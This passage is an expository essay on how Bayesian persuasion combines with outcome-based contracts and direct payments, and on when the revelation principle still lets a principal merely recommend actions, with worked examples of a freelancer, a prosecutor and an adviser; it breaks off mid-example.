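# Direct signalling schemes and the revelation principle when persuasion is combined with payments

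## What do a signal and a contract each do?

A person can influence someone else's choices without giving orders by choosing which facts to reveal or by promising money that depends on results. Economists study the first in information design, also called Bayesian persuasion, and the second in contract theory. They have mostly studied the two separately, although many ordinary documents combine them. A lost-property notice describes the item and offers a reward, and a job advertisement describes the work and gives the pay. *Hiring for An Uncertain Task* (Castiglioni and Chen, 2024) puts both into one model.

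Under the revelation principle in persuasion theory, an informed party that only reveals information loses nothing by restricting itself to recommendations such as "take the job". Castiglioni and Chen found that this result still holds with payments for some kinds of contract but not for another.

In a made-up example, a company wants to hire a freelancer to repair a fault in its billing system. The company's engineers know whether the repair is easy or hard, but the freelancer does not. The difficulty of the job is the state, the unknown fact that matters. The company is the principal, the informed party who designs the signals and the payments, and the freelancer is the agent, the party who acts. Papers on persuasion call them the sender and the receiver. Both know that four such jobs in ten are easy, and this shared starting belief is the prior. The freelancer can work carefully, which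 costs her $300 in time and trouble, or coast at no cost. A successful repair is worth $2,000 to the company.

| | Easy job | Hard job |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Chance of success if she works | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Chance of success if she coasts | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gain from working | 0.6 | 0.3 |

### Signals

A signalling scheme is a rule, announced in advance, that gives the probability of each signal in each state. Suppose the company always describes an easy job as "routine", and describes a hard job as "routine" one time in three and as "demanding" otherwise. The freelancer knows this rule. When she reads "routine" she revises her belief by Bayes' rule:

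probability of a state after a signal = (prior of the state × chance of the signal in that state) ÷ overall chance of the signal

The job is easy and described as "routine" with probability 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and hard but described as "routine" with probability 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. The signal "routine" therefore appears with probability 0.6, and after seeing it she believes the job is easy with probability 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 2/3, which is her posterior. After "demanding", her posterior probability that the job is easy is zero.

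Her beliefs still average to the prior, since 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.4. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction, so every distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior comes from some signalling scheme. These schemes range from full revelation, which tells the agent the state, to one that tells her nothing.

A signal can change what someone does without any payment. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor faces a judge who believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and convicts at 0.5 or above. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. A finding of guilt raises the judge's posterior to exactly 0.5, so she convicts. This happens 60 percent of the time, against 30 percent under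 full revelation, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. But no description of the job will make the freelancer work for free, because the work costs her $300.

All of this assumes that the company commits to its rule before it learns the state and cannot depart from it afterwards. When the job is hard, the company would rather write "routine" every time, and a freelancer who expected that would learn nothing from the word. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the assumption is strong, but argue that it fits a school that adopts a coarse grading policy, or a drug trial whose design the researchers must register before they enrol anyone. It probably fits an ordinary recruiter less well. They also show that a sender who cannot commit never gains more than one who can, so results under commitment at least give an upper bound on the sender's gain.

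A direct scheme has at most one signal per action, and each signal recommends an action that the agent is willing to take. Kamenica and Gentzkow call such signals "straightforward". The agent is willing to follow a recommendation if it satisfies the obedience constraint, which requires the recommended action to be at least as good for the agent as any other, given the posterior that the recommendation produces.

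### Contracts

The company cannot see the freelancer's work, which is called a hidden action. It sees only the outcome, here a repaired system or a broken one, so a contract is a list of payments, one for each outcome. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard version of this problem. It also assumes that both parties are risk neutral, so they care only about expected amounts of money, and that the agent, here the freelancer, has limited liability, so payments to her are never negative.

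The cheapest contract that gets the freelancer to work takes a few lines to find. Let effort cost *c* and raise the chance of success by *D*. Suppose the company pays *b* after success and *w* after failure. Working instead of coasting costs her *c*, and with extra probability *D* it moves her from *w* to *b*. She is willing to work if

*D* × (*b* − *w*) ≥ *c*, that is, if *b* − *w* ≥ *c*/*D*.

Any payment after failure weakens her incentive, so the company sets *w* to zero and pays a bonus of *c*/*D* for success. If she knows the job is easy, the bonus is $300 ÷ 0.6 = $500. If she knows it is hard, the bonus is $300 ÷ 0.3 = $1,000, because effort raises her chance of success by less. Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) use the same two effort levels and two outcomes, but the agent may dislike risk and must do at least as well as she would elsewhere. The freelancer always meets that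 last condition, since she can coast at no cost and never has to pay anything.

She also expects to earn more than her effort costs her. On a hard job her expected pay is 0.4 × $1,000 = $400 for $300 worth of effort, and the extra $100 is her rent. Limited liability protects this rent. Without that rule, the company could pay her $900 for success and charge her $100 for failure. The gap between the two outcomes would still be $1,000, so she would still work, but her expected pay would fall to $300.

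Signals affect the calculation through *D*. After "routine" the freelancer thinks the job is easy with probability 2/3, so she expects effort to raise the chance of success by 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.5, and a bonus of $600 is enough to induce effort. With no information she expects a gain of 0.42 and needs about $714. Each posterior therefore has a best contract and a resulting profit for the company: $1,350 when she is sure the job is easy, $400 when she is sure it is hard, and about $1,027 after "routine". The value function assigns this profit to each posterior.

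Contract theorists also use "information design" to mean the design of what the principal learns about the agent's effort. Xia (2026), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, compares performance measures by how cheaply they let a principal motivate an agent. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem*, let a planner choose what the principal observes about the action. They point out that this is a different problem because the agent's action, unlike the state of the world, responds to the information structure, and because the parties share a prior over states but have none over actions. Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, list the two lines of work side by side. In the company's problem, only the freelancer's knowledge of the job is open to design, and what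 the company learns about her effort is fixed at success or failure.

### Both tools together

With both tools in use, Castiglioni and Chen's order of moves is as follows.

1. The principal commits to a signalling scheme and a payment rule.
2. Chance settles the state, according to the prior.
3. The principal observes the state and draws a signal with the announced probabilities.
4. The agent sees the signal, updates her belief and chooses an action.
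5. An outcome follows, with odds that depend on the action and the state, and the principal pays what the rule requires.

Because the company commits before learning the state, its choice of offer reveals nothing about the state. If it chose the offer afterwards, the offer itself would be evidence, and a $1,000 bonus would suggest a hard job. Economists study that situation separately, as the problem of the informed principal. In *Complete Contracts under Incomplete Information*, Curello, Lyu and Zhang (2024) have the principal announce the payments at the same time as the signal, but they also avoid this complication by having the principal commit to disclose what it learns.

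The bonuses above leave the freelancer indifferent between working and coasting, and the theory assumes that she then does what the principal prefers. This assumption can affect the principal's profit. The survey by Dütting and colleagues has an example with three actions, which cost the agent 0, 1 and 2, and three outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal. The optimal contract pays 3 for the best outcome and nothing otherwise. The action costing 1 produces that outcome with probability 1/2 and the action costing 2 produces it with probability 5/6, so the agent nets 0.5 from either. The principal earns 3.5 if the agent picks the costlier action and 2.5 if she picks the cheaper one. The assumption is still fairly harmless, because a tiny increase in the payment would make the agent strictly prefer the costlier action. Without the assumption, there would often be no cheapest contract, because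 any payment that worked could be lowered slightly and still work.

### Three kinds of contract

The payment always depends on the outcome. Castiglioni and Chen distinguish contracts by what else it may depend on.

| Contract | Payment may also vary with | Does the agent know the exact schedule before acting? | Name in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | nothing | yes | single explicit contract |
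| Signal-dependent | the signal | yes | menu of explicit contracts |
| State-dependent | the signal and the state | no | ambiguous contract |

A single contract can be expensive because it offers the same payment terms for every job. If the company fully reveals the difficulty and wants the freelancer to work either way, a single contract must offer $1,000 on easy jobs too, since $500 would not be enough on the hard ones.

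A signal-dependent contract is like a set of job advertisements, each with its own description and salary. The company might offer $600 for a job it describes as "routine" and $1,000 for one it describes as "demanding". The word "menu" is a little misleading, because the signal the agent receives, rather than her own choice, determines which contract applies. *Opaque Contracts* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2023) gives the example of a ride-hailing platform that messages drivers who usually work at busy times, telling them they will earn $15 a ride.

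Under a state-dependent contract, the agent does not know exactly what she will get. Castiglioni and Chen give the examples of a notice promising "a generous reward" and a year-end bonus of between one and six months' salary. Haupt and Hitzig describe a firm that tells all its staff that half of them will receive a small bonus and half a large one, without mentioning that their division determines which. In their model, workers take the description at face value instead of reasoning about the firm's strategy, though the problem is mathematically equivalent to one with Bayesian updating. After "routine", the company could similarly pay $500 for success on an easy job and $1,000 on a hard one. The freelancer does not know which applies, but she expects effort to bring her 2/3 × 0.6 × $500 + 1/3 × 0.3 × $1,000 = $300 more, which just covers its cost. Such a promise is enforceable only if the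 state eventually becomes known. Curello and colleagues suggest an influencer whose pay depends on the size of a livestream's audience, which anyone can check afterwards.

Each kind of contract includes the previous one as a special case, so in theory the added flexibility can only help the company.

The name "ambiguous contract" has another meaning that is at least as common. In *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023), the principal posts a set of payment schedules, and the agent judges each action by the schedule that would be worst for her. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (2025) keeps that meaning, which doesn't require an unknown state. This agent would plan on $500 if the bonus could be either $500 or $1,000, whereas Castiglioni and Chen's agent weighs the two amounts by how likely she thinks each state is. The name "state-dependent contract" avoids the confusion.

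Now suppose the company reveals the truth about every job and uses a signal-dependent contract that pays a $500 bonus after "easy" and a $1,000 bonus after "hard". The freelancer works in both cases. A direct scheme allows only one signal that leads to work, so the company would have to merge the two into a single "take the job" sent in both states. Without payments, Kamenica and Gentzkow's result guarantees that the company loses nothing by merging them. With payments, a freelancer who hears only "take the job" still holds her prior belief, and the bonus that gets her to work is about $714. Does the company do as well as before? More generally, is one signal per action enough?

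## Why is it enough to recommend actions when no money is paid?

Without payments, one signal per action is enough. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved this by merging signals that lead to the same action, which shows that for any signalling scheme, some direct scheme gives the principal the same expected payoff. Some authors call this the obedience principle or the recommendation principle instead of the revelation principle.

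### The merging proof

The prior probability of state ω is *p*(ω), and the scheme sends signal *s* in that state with probability π(*s* | ω). The product *p*(ω)π(*s* | ω) is the probability that the state is ω and the signal is *s*. The agent gets *u*(*a*, ω) from action *a* in state ω, and the principal gets *v*(*a*, ω). Below, Σ means a sum over all states.

Suppose the agent chooses *a* after signal *s*. Then no other action *b* would serve her better, which is the obedience constraint:

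Σ *p*(ω) π(*s* | ω) [*u*(*a*, ω) − *u*(*b*, ω)] ≥ 0 for every *b*.

(Strictly, the constraint uses her posterior, which is *p*(ω)π(*s* | ω) divided by the overall chance of *s*. Dividing every term by the same positive number does not change the sign of the sum.)

Suppose she also chooses *a* after a different signal *t*:

Σ *p*(ω) π(*t* | ω) [*u*(*a*, ω) − *u*(*b*, ω)] ≥ 0 for every *b*.

Adding the two lines gives

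Σ *p*(ω) [π(*s* | ω) + π(*t* | ω)] [*u*(*a*, ω) − *u*(*b*, ω)] ≥ 0 for every *b*.

Now let the principal send a single signal whenever it would have sent either *s* or *t*. In state ω it sends this signal with probability π(*s* | ω) + π(*t* | ω), so the last line is the obedience constraint for the merged signal, and the agent still chooses *a*. In every state the agent takes each action with the same probability as before, so both players' expected payoffs stay the same. Repeating this step leaves at most one signal per action, and the principal can replace each signal with a recommendation to take the action it leads to.

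If the agent would take the job after learning *s* and also after learning *t*, she would take it after learning only that one of the two is true.

The proof requires the bracket [*u*(*a*, ω) − *u*(*b*, ω)] to be the same in both lines. The signal affects the agent's gain from obeying only through the probabilities, and the gain is linear in those. If each signal also changed the bracket, for example because it came with its own bonus, adding the two lines would not give the obedience constraint of a merged signal.

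### How much the proof needs linearity

The agent's gain is linear in the probabilities because she maximises expected payoff, and people do not always do that. A customer deciding whether to join a queue may dislike uncertainty about the wait as well as the wait itself. *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink, 2022) studies such agents and gives an example in which merging fails. There are four equally likely states, 0 to 3, and the agent acts only if one particular state among 0, 1 and 2 has probability at least 2/3. It is as if she could buy a ticket for 2/3, name one of those three states, and receive 1 if she is right.

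The principal wants her to buy. It names the state truthfully when the state is 0, 1 or 2, and names one of those three at random when the state is 3. Each signal leaves her three-quarters sure of the state it names, so she always buys. If the principal merges the three signals into one, she learns nothing, gives each state a probability of 1/4, and never buys. With only two signals, the principal can get her to buy at most 3/8 of the time. A signal persuades her only if it makes one state at least two-thirds likely. Each state has a prior of 1/4, so such a signal can appear with probability at most 1/4 ÷ 2/3 = 3/8. Two such signals would cover at most 3/4 of cases, so only one of the two can persuade her.

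The ticket example also suggests that the result can be repaired if the model counts buying and naming state 0 as a different action from buying and naming state 1. Each action then gets its own recommendation, and the merging proof holds again.

The result needs only part of the linearity. In *The Recommendation Principle in Information Design*, Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano (2025) consider an agent with no private characteristics, whose choice depends only on her posterior. They show that recommendations suffice for every prior if and only if the beliefs at which each action is best form a convex set, meaning that an action that is best at two beliefs is also best at every mixture of them. The ticket buyer violates this condition, since she buys when nearly sure of either state but not when she thinks each has an even chance. Expected-payoff maximisers always satisfy it, but so do some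 other agents. With two states and two actions, for instance, the payoff curves can bend as long as they cross only once.

Murra-Anton and colleagues also show that merging does not require the principal to commit. Under the same convexity condition, if the game without commitment has an equilibrium, it also has one in which the principal only recommends actions and the agent follows them.

### The prosecutor, worked through

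In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, the judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and the prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Because direct schemes are enough, the prosecutor needs only two recommendations, "convict" and "acquit".

Let *g* be the probability that the defendant is guilty and the recommendation is "convict", and let *n* be the probability that he is innocent and the recommendation is "convict". Convicting instead of acquitting gains the judge 1 if he is guilty and loses her 1 if he is innocent, so her obedience constraint is

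*g* − *n* ≥ 0.

The prosecutor wants *g* + *n* to be as large as possible. Since *g* cannot exceed the prior of 0.3 and *n* cannot exceed *g*, his best choice is *g* = *n* = 0.3, which gives a conviction rate of 0.6. The 3/7 in his investigation is *n* = 0.3 divided by the 0.7 of defendants who are innocent. The remaining 0.4 of defendants are all innocent, so the judge also obeys "acquit". By the revelation principle, no investigation can achieve a higher conviction rate, however many findings it can produce.

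The judge gets the verdict right with probability 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, the same as if she acquitted everyone, so the prosecutor gets all the benefit of the investigation.

Now suppose the prosecutor splits "convict" into two reports, "fingerprints" and "witness". If he splits guilty and innocent defendants in the same proportions, the judge's posterior probability of guilt is exactly 0.5 after either report, so she convicts, and merging the reports restores the original scheme. If he splits them unevenly, he loses convictions. Suppose the joint probability of "fingerprints" is 0.2 with guilt and 0.1 with innocence, which leaves 0.1 and 0.2 for "witness". After "witness" the judge's posterior is 1/3, so she acquits, and the conviction rate falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

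Merging becomes more interesting when the two reports carry different information and both lead to conviction, as in this scheme, which is not optimal:

| Report | Guilty | Innocent | Posterior of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2/3 | convict |
| Witness | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1/2 | convict |
| Nothing found | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | acquit |
| *First two merged* | *0.3* | *0.2* | *3/5* | *convict* |

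The conviction rate is 0.5 both before and after the merger. The judge no longer knows which kind of evidence she is looking at, but that knowledge never changed her verdict. The merger also leaves the slack in her constraint. Since 0.3 exceeds 0.2, the prosecutor can add another 0.1 of innocent defendants and bring the conviction rate back to 0.6. Merging signals that lead to *different* actions, however, can change the verdict. If he merged all three reports, the judge would be left with her prior of 0.3 and would never convict.

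Two features of this optimum hold more generally, under mild conditions. An agent who takes the action the principal likes least is certain that it is right for her, and an agent who is left uncertain is indifferent between two actions. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that a car salesman might tell some buyers that a car is not for them, because his frankness makes the remaining buyers more willing to pay.

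### The same result as a picture

Without payments, the principal has no contract to choose, so the value function is the principal's expected payoff as a function of the agent's posterior, assuming that the agent responds with her best action. For the prosecutor, it is a step function, equal to 0 when the posterior probability of guilt is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise.

Suppose two signals lead the agent to take the same action *a*. Merging them replaces the two beliefs they produce with a weighted average of those beliefs. The agent still takes *a* at the merged belief, because the set of beliefs at which the agent takes *a* is convex. The principal's expected payoff from *a* is an average of *v*(*a*, ω) weighted by the probabilities of the states, so it is linear in beliefs and merging the signals does not change it.

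The principal can choose any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, and it earns the average of the value function over those posteriors. The most it can earn is therefore the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that lies nowhere below the value function. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this curve the concave closure, and others call it the concave envelope. For the prosecutor, it rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5 and is flat after that, so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The optimal scheme produces the posteriors at the two ends of the sloping segment, 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, which average to 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

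If the value function is already concave, the envelope coincides with it and the principal gains nothing from revealing information. If it is convex, full revelation is optimal. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply this to a lobbyist who funds a study to influence a politician. The politician wants the policy to match the state ω, while the lobbyist wants it to equal αω + (1 − α)ω\*, where ω\* is a fixed policy that the lobbyist's employer favours. The only part of the lobbyist's payoff that depends on the study is (2α − 1) times the square of the politician's expectation of ω. This is convex when α is above 1/2, so the lobbyist funds a fully revealing study, and concave when α is below 1/2, so the lobbyist funds no study. Perhaps surprisingly, the size of ω\* makes no difference, although it also affects how much the two disagree.

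*The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) gives a way to check that a scheme is optimal. If each state is assigned a number, called its price, so that the expected price at every belief is at least the value function, then no scheme can earn more than the expected price at the prior. In the courtroom example, prices of 2 for guilt and 0 for innocence meet this condition. The expected price at the prior is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which the prosecutor's scheme attains, so the scheme is optimal. Guilt has a price of 2 because each guilty defendant yields his own conviction and enough credibility to convict one innocent defendant. With finitely many states, there are always prices whose expected value at the prior equals the optimum.

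### A linear program

The picture is hard to draw with more than three states, but the revelation principle also turns the search for the best scheme into a standard computation. Let *x*(*a*, ω) be the probability that the state is ω and the principal recommends *a*. The principal chooses these numbers to

maximise the sum of *x*(*a*, ω) *v*(*a*, ω) over all actions and states, subject to

- Σ *x*(*a*, ω) [*u*(*a*, ω) − *u*(*b*, ω)] ≥ 0 for every recommended action *a* and every alternative *b*,
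- the *x*(*a*, ω) for each state ω adding up to *p*(ω) over all actions,
- no *x*(*a*, ω) being negative.

The goal and the constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which can be solved in time polynomial in its size. With ten actions and a hundred states, it has 1,000 variables, 90 obedience constraints and 100 totals to match. *Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality* (Dughmi, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2019) uses the same program with an added term for payments, and setting that term to zero gives the version here.

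Without the revelation principle, the principal would not know in advance which signals to use or how the agent would respond to each. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, restate the known bound that one signal per state is enough. Even so, with a hundred signals and ten actions, a naive search would have to consider 10¹⁰⁰ ways of matching signals to actions.

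The program can still be very large if there are many states. Suppose a recruiter recommends one of 20 applicants, each of whom is weak, average or strong. A state describes all 20 applicants at once, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, states. Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, found a polynomial-time method for the case in which the applicants' qualities are independent draws from the same distribution. They treat the recommendation like a single-item auction with the actions as bidders, and use tools from auction theory. According to *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2020), they also proved that the problem is #P-hard when the draws are independent but come from different distributions. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle, for which nobody knows a fast method.

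Dughmi and colleagues show that when the prior treats all actions alike, in every state the optimal scheme recommends the action with the highest sum of the principal's payoff and a fixed multiple of the agent's payoff. The multiple is the smallest one at which the agent obeys. With a multiple of zero, the scheme would always recommend the principal's favourite action, which the agent might not take, and with a very large multiple it would always recommend the agent's favourite.

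### Myerson's revelation principle is a different result

Economists more often use "revelation principle" for a result associated with Roger Myerson, about agents who hold private information that the principal wants. Suppose the freelancer knew how skilled she was and the company did not. The company could use any game to learn this, such as a series of offers and counteroffers. Myerson's principle implies that it could do just as well by asking her how skilled she is, under rules that make it best for her to answer honestly.

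In Myerson's revelation principle, the agent passes information to the principal and must be willing to report it truthfully, whereas in persuasion the principal passes information to the agent, who must be willing to follow the recommendation. Kamenica and Gentzkow call the two results closely analogous, but point out that Myerson takes what people know as given, while in persuasion the principal designs it. In both cases, the simple scheme reproduces one equilibrium of the more complicated one.

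### Which equilibrium?

Like the freelancer, the judge is assumed to break ties in the principal's favour, and with one agent this again matters little. If the prosecutor aimed for a posterior of 0.51, the judge would still convict 0.3 ÷ 0.51, or about 59 percent, of defendants. Merging signals that lead to the same action also works when the agent breaks ties against the principal, because it creates no new ties. If the agent chose *a* after each original signal, *a* was at least as good for her as any other action *c* each time. She can therefore be indifferent between *a* and *c* after the merged signal only if she was indifferent after every original signal. However, *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) shows that direct schemes can be suboptimal if the agent may choose any action that is close to best.

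With several agents, the choice of equilibrium matters much more. In *What it is to Obey*, Whitmeyer (2026) considers a principal who sends private signals to agents whose payoffs depend on each other's actions. Such a game can have several equilibria, and the principal might judge a scheme by the best, the worst, or something in between. It was already known that restricting attention to obedient recommendations is harmless if the principal judges by the best equilibrium. Whitmeyer proves that, when there is an unknown state, no other way of judging makes the restriction harmless in every such game.

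The proof uses a game with two agents. Each has one of two roles and a target action that depends on the state. The leader gets 0 for choosing its target and −1 otherwise, whatever the other agent does. The follower wants to choose its target if the leader does and the other action if the leader does not. The principal does best when both choose their targets.

A direct scheme can tell each agent only which action to take. Each then thinks he is equally likely to be the leader or the follower, and his average payoff over the two roles is 0 if both obey or both do the opposite, and −1 if only one obeys. Both obeying is therefore an equilibrium, but so is both disobeying, which is worse for the principal. If the principal also tells the agents their roles, the leader certainly chooses his target, the follower matches him, and the bad equilibrium disappears. Merging the signals for the two roles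 therefore still lets the agents obey, but removes the information that rules out both disobeying.

This doesn't affect the company and its single freelancer, but it would matter if the company were hiring a team. The original result guarantees only that the direct scheme has *an* equilibrium as good as the one it replaces. Whitmeyer finds that if there is no unknown state and the principal's signals only help the agents coordinate, recommendations also suffice for a principal who judges a scheme by its worst equilibrium.

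A companion paper, *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer 2026), proves the same kind of result for Myerson's principle, with the help of payments. Suppose payoffs are additively separable in money, the agents' private information is independent and concerns only their own payoffs, and payments are unrestricted. Then the principal can come as close as it likes to its payoff in any equilibrium with a direct scheme whose only equilibrium is honesty. The construction adds payments between agents that cancel out on average when everyone is honest, and scales them up until no dishonest equilibrium remains. Some of those payments go from the agents to the principal, so the construction would not work under limited liability.

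## Does paying for an action the principal can see change the answer?

One signal per action is still enough when the principal can see what the agent does and pays her for it directly. For example, the company might watch the freelancer work instead of inferring her effort from whether the repair succeeds. In the model Dughmi and colleagues study, the principal commits to a scheme that recommends actions and to a payment *z*(*a*) for each action *a*. The agent receives *z*(*a*) if the scheme recommends *a* and she takes it, and nothing otherwise.

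They restrict the principal to direct schemes from the start, based on Kamenica and Gentzkow's result, but that result has no payments in it. A principal with two signals for the same action could attach a different payment to each, and it isn't obvious that doing so never helps the principal. The missing step is short, and Geffner (2026) includes a version of it in a longer proof in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*.

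### Merging signals that carry different payments

Suppose the agent takes *a* after signal *s*, which comes with a payment *z*(*s*), and also after signal *t*, which comes with *z*(*t*). After *s*, her obedience constraint against any other action *b* is

Σ *p*(ω) π(*s* | ω) [*u*(*a*, ω) + *z*(*s*) − *u*(*b*, ω)] ≥ 0,

and the constraint after *t* has the same form. The brackets now differ between the two signals, which the proof without payments could not allow. But *z*(*s*) is the same in every state, so it comes out of the sum. If *q*(*s*) is the overall chance of signal *s*, the constraint becomes

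*q*(*s*) *z*(*s*) + Σ *p*(ω) π(*s* | ω) [*u*(*a*, ω) − *u*(*b*, ω)] ≥ 0.

Adding the constraint for *t* gives

*q*(*s*) *z*(*s*) + *q*(*t*) *z*(*t*) + Σ *p*(ω) [π(*s* | ω) + π(*t* | ω)] [*u*(*a*, ω) − *u*(*b*, ω)] ≥ 0.

This is the obedience constraint of a merged signal that carries the average payment, [*q*(*s*)*z*(*s*) + *q*(*t*)*z*(*t*)] ÷ [*q*(*s*) + *q*(*t*)]. The agent acts as before in every state, and the principal pays the same amount on average. If neither payment was negative, the average isn't either, so merging preserves limited liability.

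For example, suppose that an easy job costs the freelancer $200 worth of time and a hard one $500, and that the company wants every job done. As before, it describes all easy jobs and a third of the hard ones as "routine". After "routine" she thinks the job is easy with probability 2/3, so her expected cost is $300 and the company offers that as the fee. After "demanding" it has to offer $500. "Routine" comes up 60 percent of the time, so the average fee is 0.6 × $300 + 0.4 × $500 = $380. If the company only ever says "take the job", her expected cost is 0.4 × $200 + 0.6 × $500 = $380, so the company can get every job done for the same average fee by offering a flat $380.

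Promising money for actions the principal does not recommend would only make the recommended action harder to obtain. Luo (2025) points out in *Paying and Persuading* that the principal can also replace a state-dependent payment with its average after each signal, because the agent responds only to the payment she expects at that point.

### How much the principal has to pay

With direct schemes, the principal chooses *x*(*a*, ω), the probability that the state is ω and it recommends *a*, together with the payments. The program from the previous section is then no longer linear, because the expected cost of paying for *a* multiplies two unknowns, *x*(*a*, ω) and *z*(*a*). Dughmi and colleagues get around this by choosing the expected payment instead:

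*P*(*a*) = *z*(*a*) × the overall chance of recommending *a*.

The principal now maximises the sum of *x*(*a*, ω) *v*(*a*, ω) over all actions and states, minus the sum of the *P*(*a*), subject to

*P*(*a*) + Σ *x*(*a*, ω) [*u*(*a*, ω) − *u*(*b*, ω)] ≥ 0 for every *a* and every alternative *b*.

The problem is linear again, with one extra variable per action. Ten actions and a hundred states give 1,010 variables instead of 1,000. Dividing *P*(*a*) by the probability of recommending *a* gives the actual payment.

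The constraints also show how much money a given scheme needs. For each action *a*, let

*T*(*a*) = the largest value, over all alternatives *b*, of Σ *x*(*a*, ω) [*u*(*b*, ω) − *u*(*a*, ω)].

The agent follows every recommendation exactly when *P*(*a*) is at least *T*(*a*) for every *a*. If *T*(*a*) is positive, it is the least the principal must pay for *a*. If it is negative, the agent strictly prefers to follow the recommendation, and the principal could charge her up to −*T*(*a*) for doing so. Large enough payments therefore make the agent follow any scheme, however bad its advice is for her. Without payments, she follows every recommendation only if no threshold is positive.

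### Why the agent's payoff counts double

Dughmi and colleagues show that when money can flow in both directions and there are two actions, the principal should recommend the action that maximises its own payoff plus *twice* the agent's, whatever the prior. It should not simply recommend the action with the highest total payoff and settle the difference in cash.

Their proof uses duality, but simple accounting gives the same answer. Let *R* be the agent's expected payoff from following recommendations, before any payment, and let *C* be the sum of her expected payoffs from the two actions, which is the same under every scheme. Disobeying means taking the other action, so on average it gives her *C* − *R*. The payments must cover the difference, (*C* − *R*) − *R* = *C* − 2*R*. Raising *R* by a dollar saves the principal two dollars, because following becomes a dollar better and disobeying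 a dollar worse.

They test the tempting argument on a small example with two actions. Each action is worth 0 or 1 to the principal and 0 or 1 to the agent. The four values are independent, and 0 and 1 are equally likely.

- If the principal maximises the plain total and breaks ties at random, the recommended action is worth 11/16 to each of them and the other action is worth 5/16 to the agent. The principal can charge 6/16 and earns 17/16.
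- If the principal counts the agent's payoff twice, it sides with her whenever one action is good only for it and the other only for her. The recommended action is then worth only 5/8 to the principal but 3/4 to the agent. The charge rises to 1/2, and the principal earns 9/8.

With *n* actions that the prior treats alike, the other *n* − 1 actions share *C* − *R* equally, so the agent's alternative is worth (*C* − *R*)/(*n* − 1). She needs a payment of that minus *R*, or (*C* − *nR*)/(*n* − 1), and the weight on her payoff becomes *n*/(*n* − 1). That is 2 for two actions, 1.25 for five and nearly 1 for a hundred, so the tempting argument is almost right when there are many similar actions. The weight does not depend on the prior, whereas without payments the principal has to use the prior to work out how much weight will make the agent obey.

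### Two funds and an adviser

Charging someone for taking advice is odd, so the more natural case is the one with limited liability, where payments are never negative. For actions that the prior treats alike, Dughmi and colleagues prove that the principal then has only two candidates. Either it uses the best scheme without payments, or it applies the *n*/(*n* − 1) rule and pays what that requires. (Their formal statement assumes that the actions' payoffs are independent draws from one distribution, but their proof only needs the symmetry.)

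Suppose an adviser recommends one of two funds to a client. Each fund is independently a "commission" fund or a "sound" fund with equal probability. A commission fund is worth *V* to the adviser and nothing to the client, and a sound fund is worth 1 to the client and nothing to the adviser. Half the time the funds are the same type and the advice makes no difference. When they differ, the adviser recommends the commission fund with probability *q*.

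The client expects 1/4 + (1 − *q*)/2 from following the advice and 1/4 + *q*/2 from doing the opposite. He therefore follows without payment up to *q* = 1/2, and beyond that the adviser must pay him *q* − 1/2 on average. The adviser earns *V*(1/4 + *q*/2) minus the payment. Above *q* = 1/2, each increase of 0.1 brings in 0.05*V* and costs 0.1, which is worthwhile only if *V* is above 2. So the adviser either stops at 1/2 and pays nothing or goes to 1 and pays 1/2.

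| Value of a commission fund to the adviser | No payments | Payments to the client only | Payments in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V* = 1 | 0.50 (*q* = 1/2) | 0.50 (*q* = 1/2) | 0.75 (*q* = 0, client pays 0.50) |
| *V* = 3 | 1.50 (*q* = 1/2) | 1.75 (*q* = 1, client receives 0.50) | 1.75 (the same scheme) |

The top right entry depends on the client having no way to invest without the adviser. Dughmi and colleagues show this with a zero-sum example in which the agent loses 1/2 on average from one action and 3/2 from the other. If the principal can't use payments, or can only pay the agent, it can do no better than 1/2. If it can charge, it always recommends the milder action and demands 1 for taking it. This leaves the agent no worse off than the harsher action would, and the principal gets 3/2. If the payments have to average zero, it can still get 1. An agent who was free to ignore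 the scheme would take the milder action and pay nothing, so charges make sense only when the principal controls access to the actions, for instance because it manages the funds.

### Actions that are not alike

The two-candidate result can fail without symmetry. Suppose a shop knows whether a product suits a customer, who believes it does with probability 0.3. He gains $100 from buying if the product suits him and loses $100 if it doesn't, and the shop makes $150 on each sale. A payment for following the advice "buy" is a discount.

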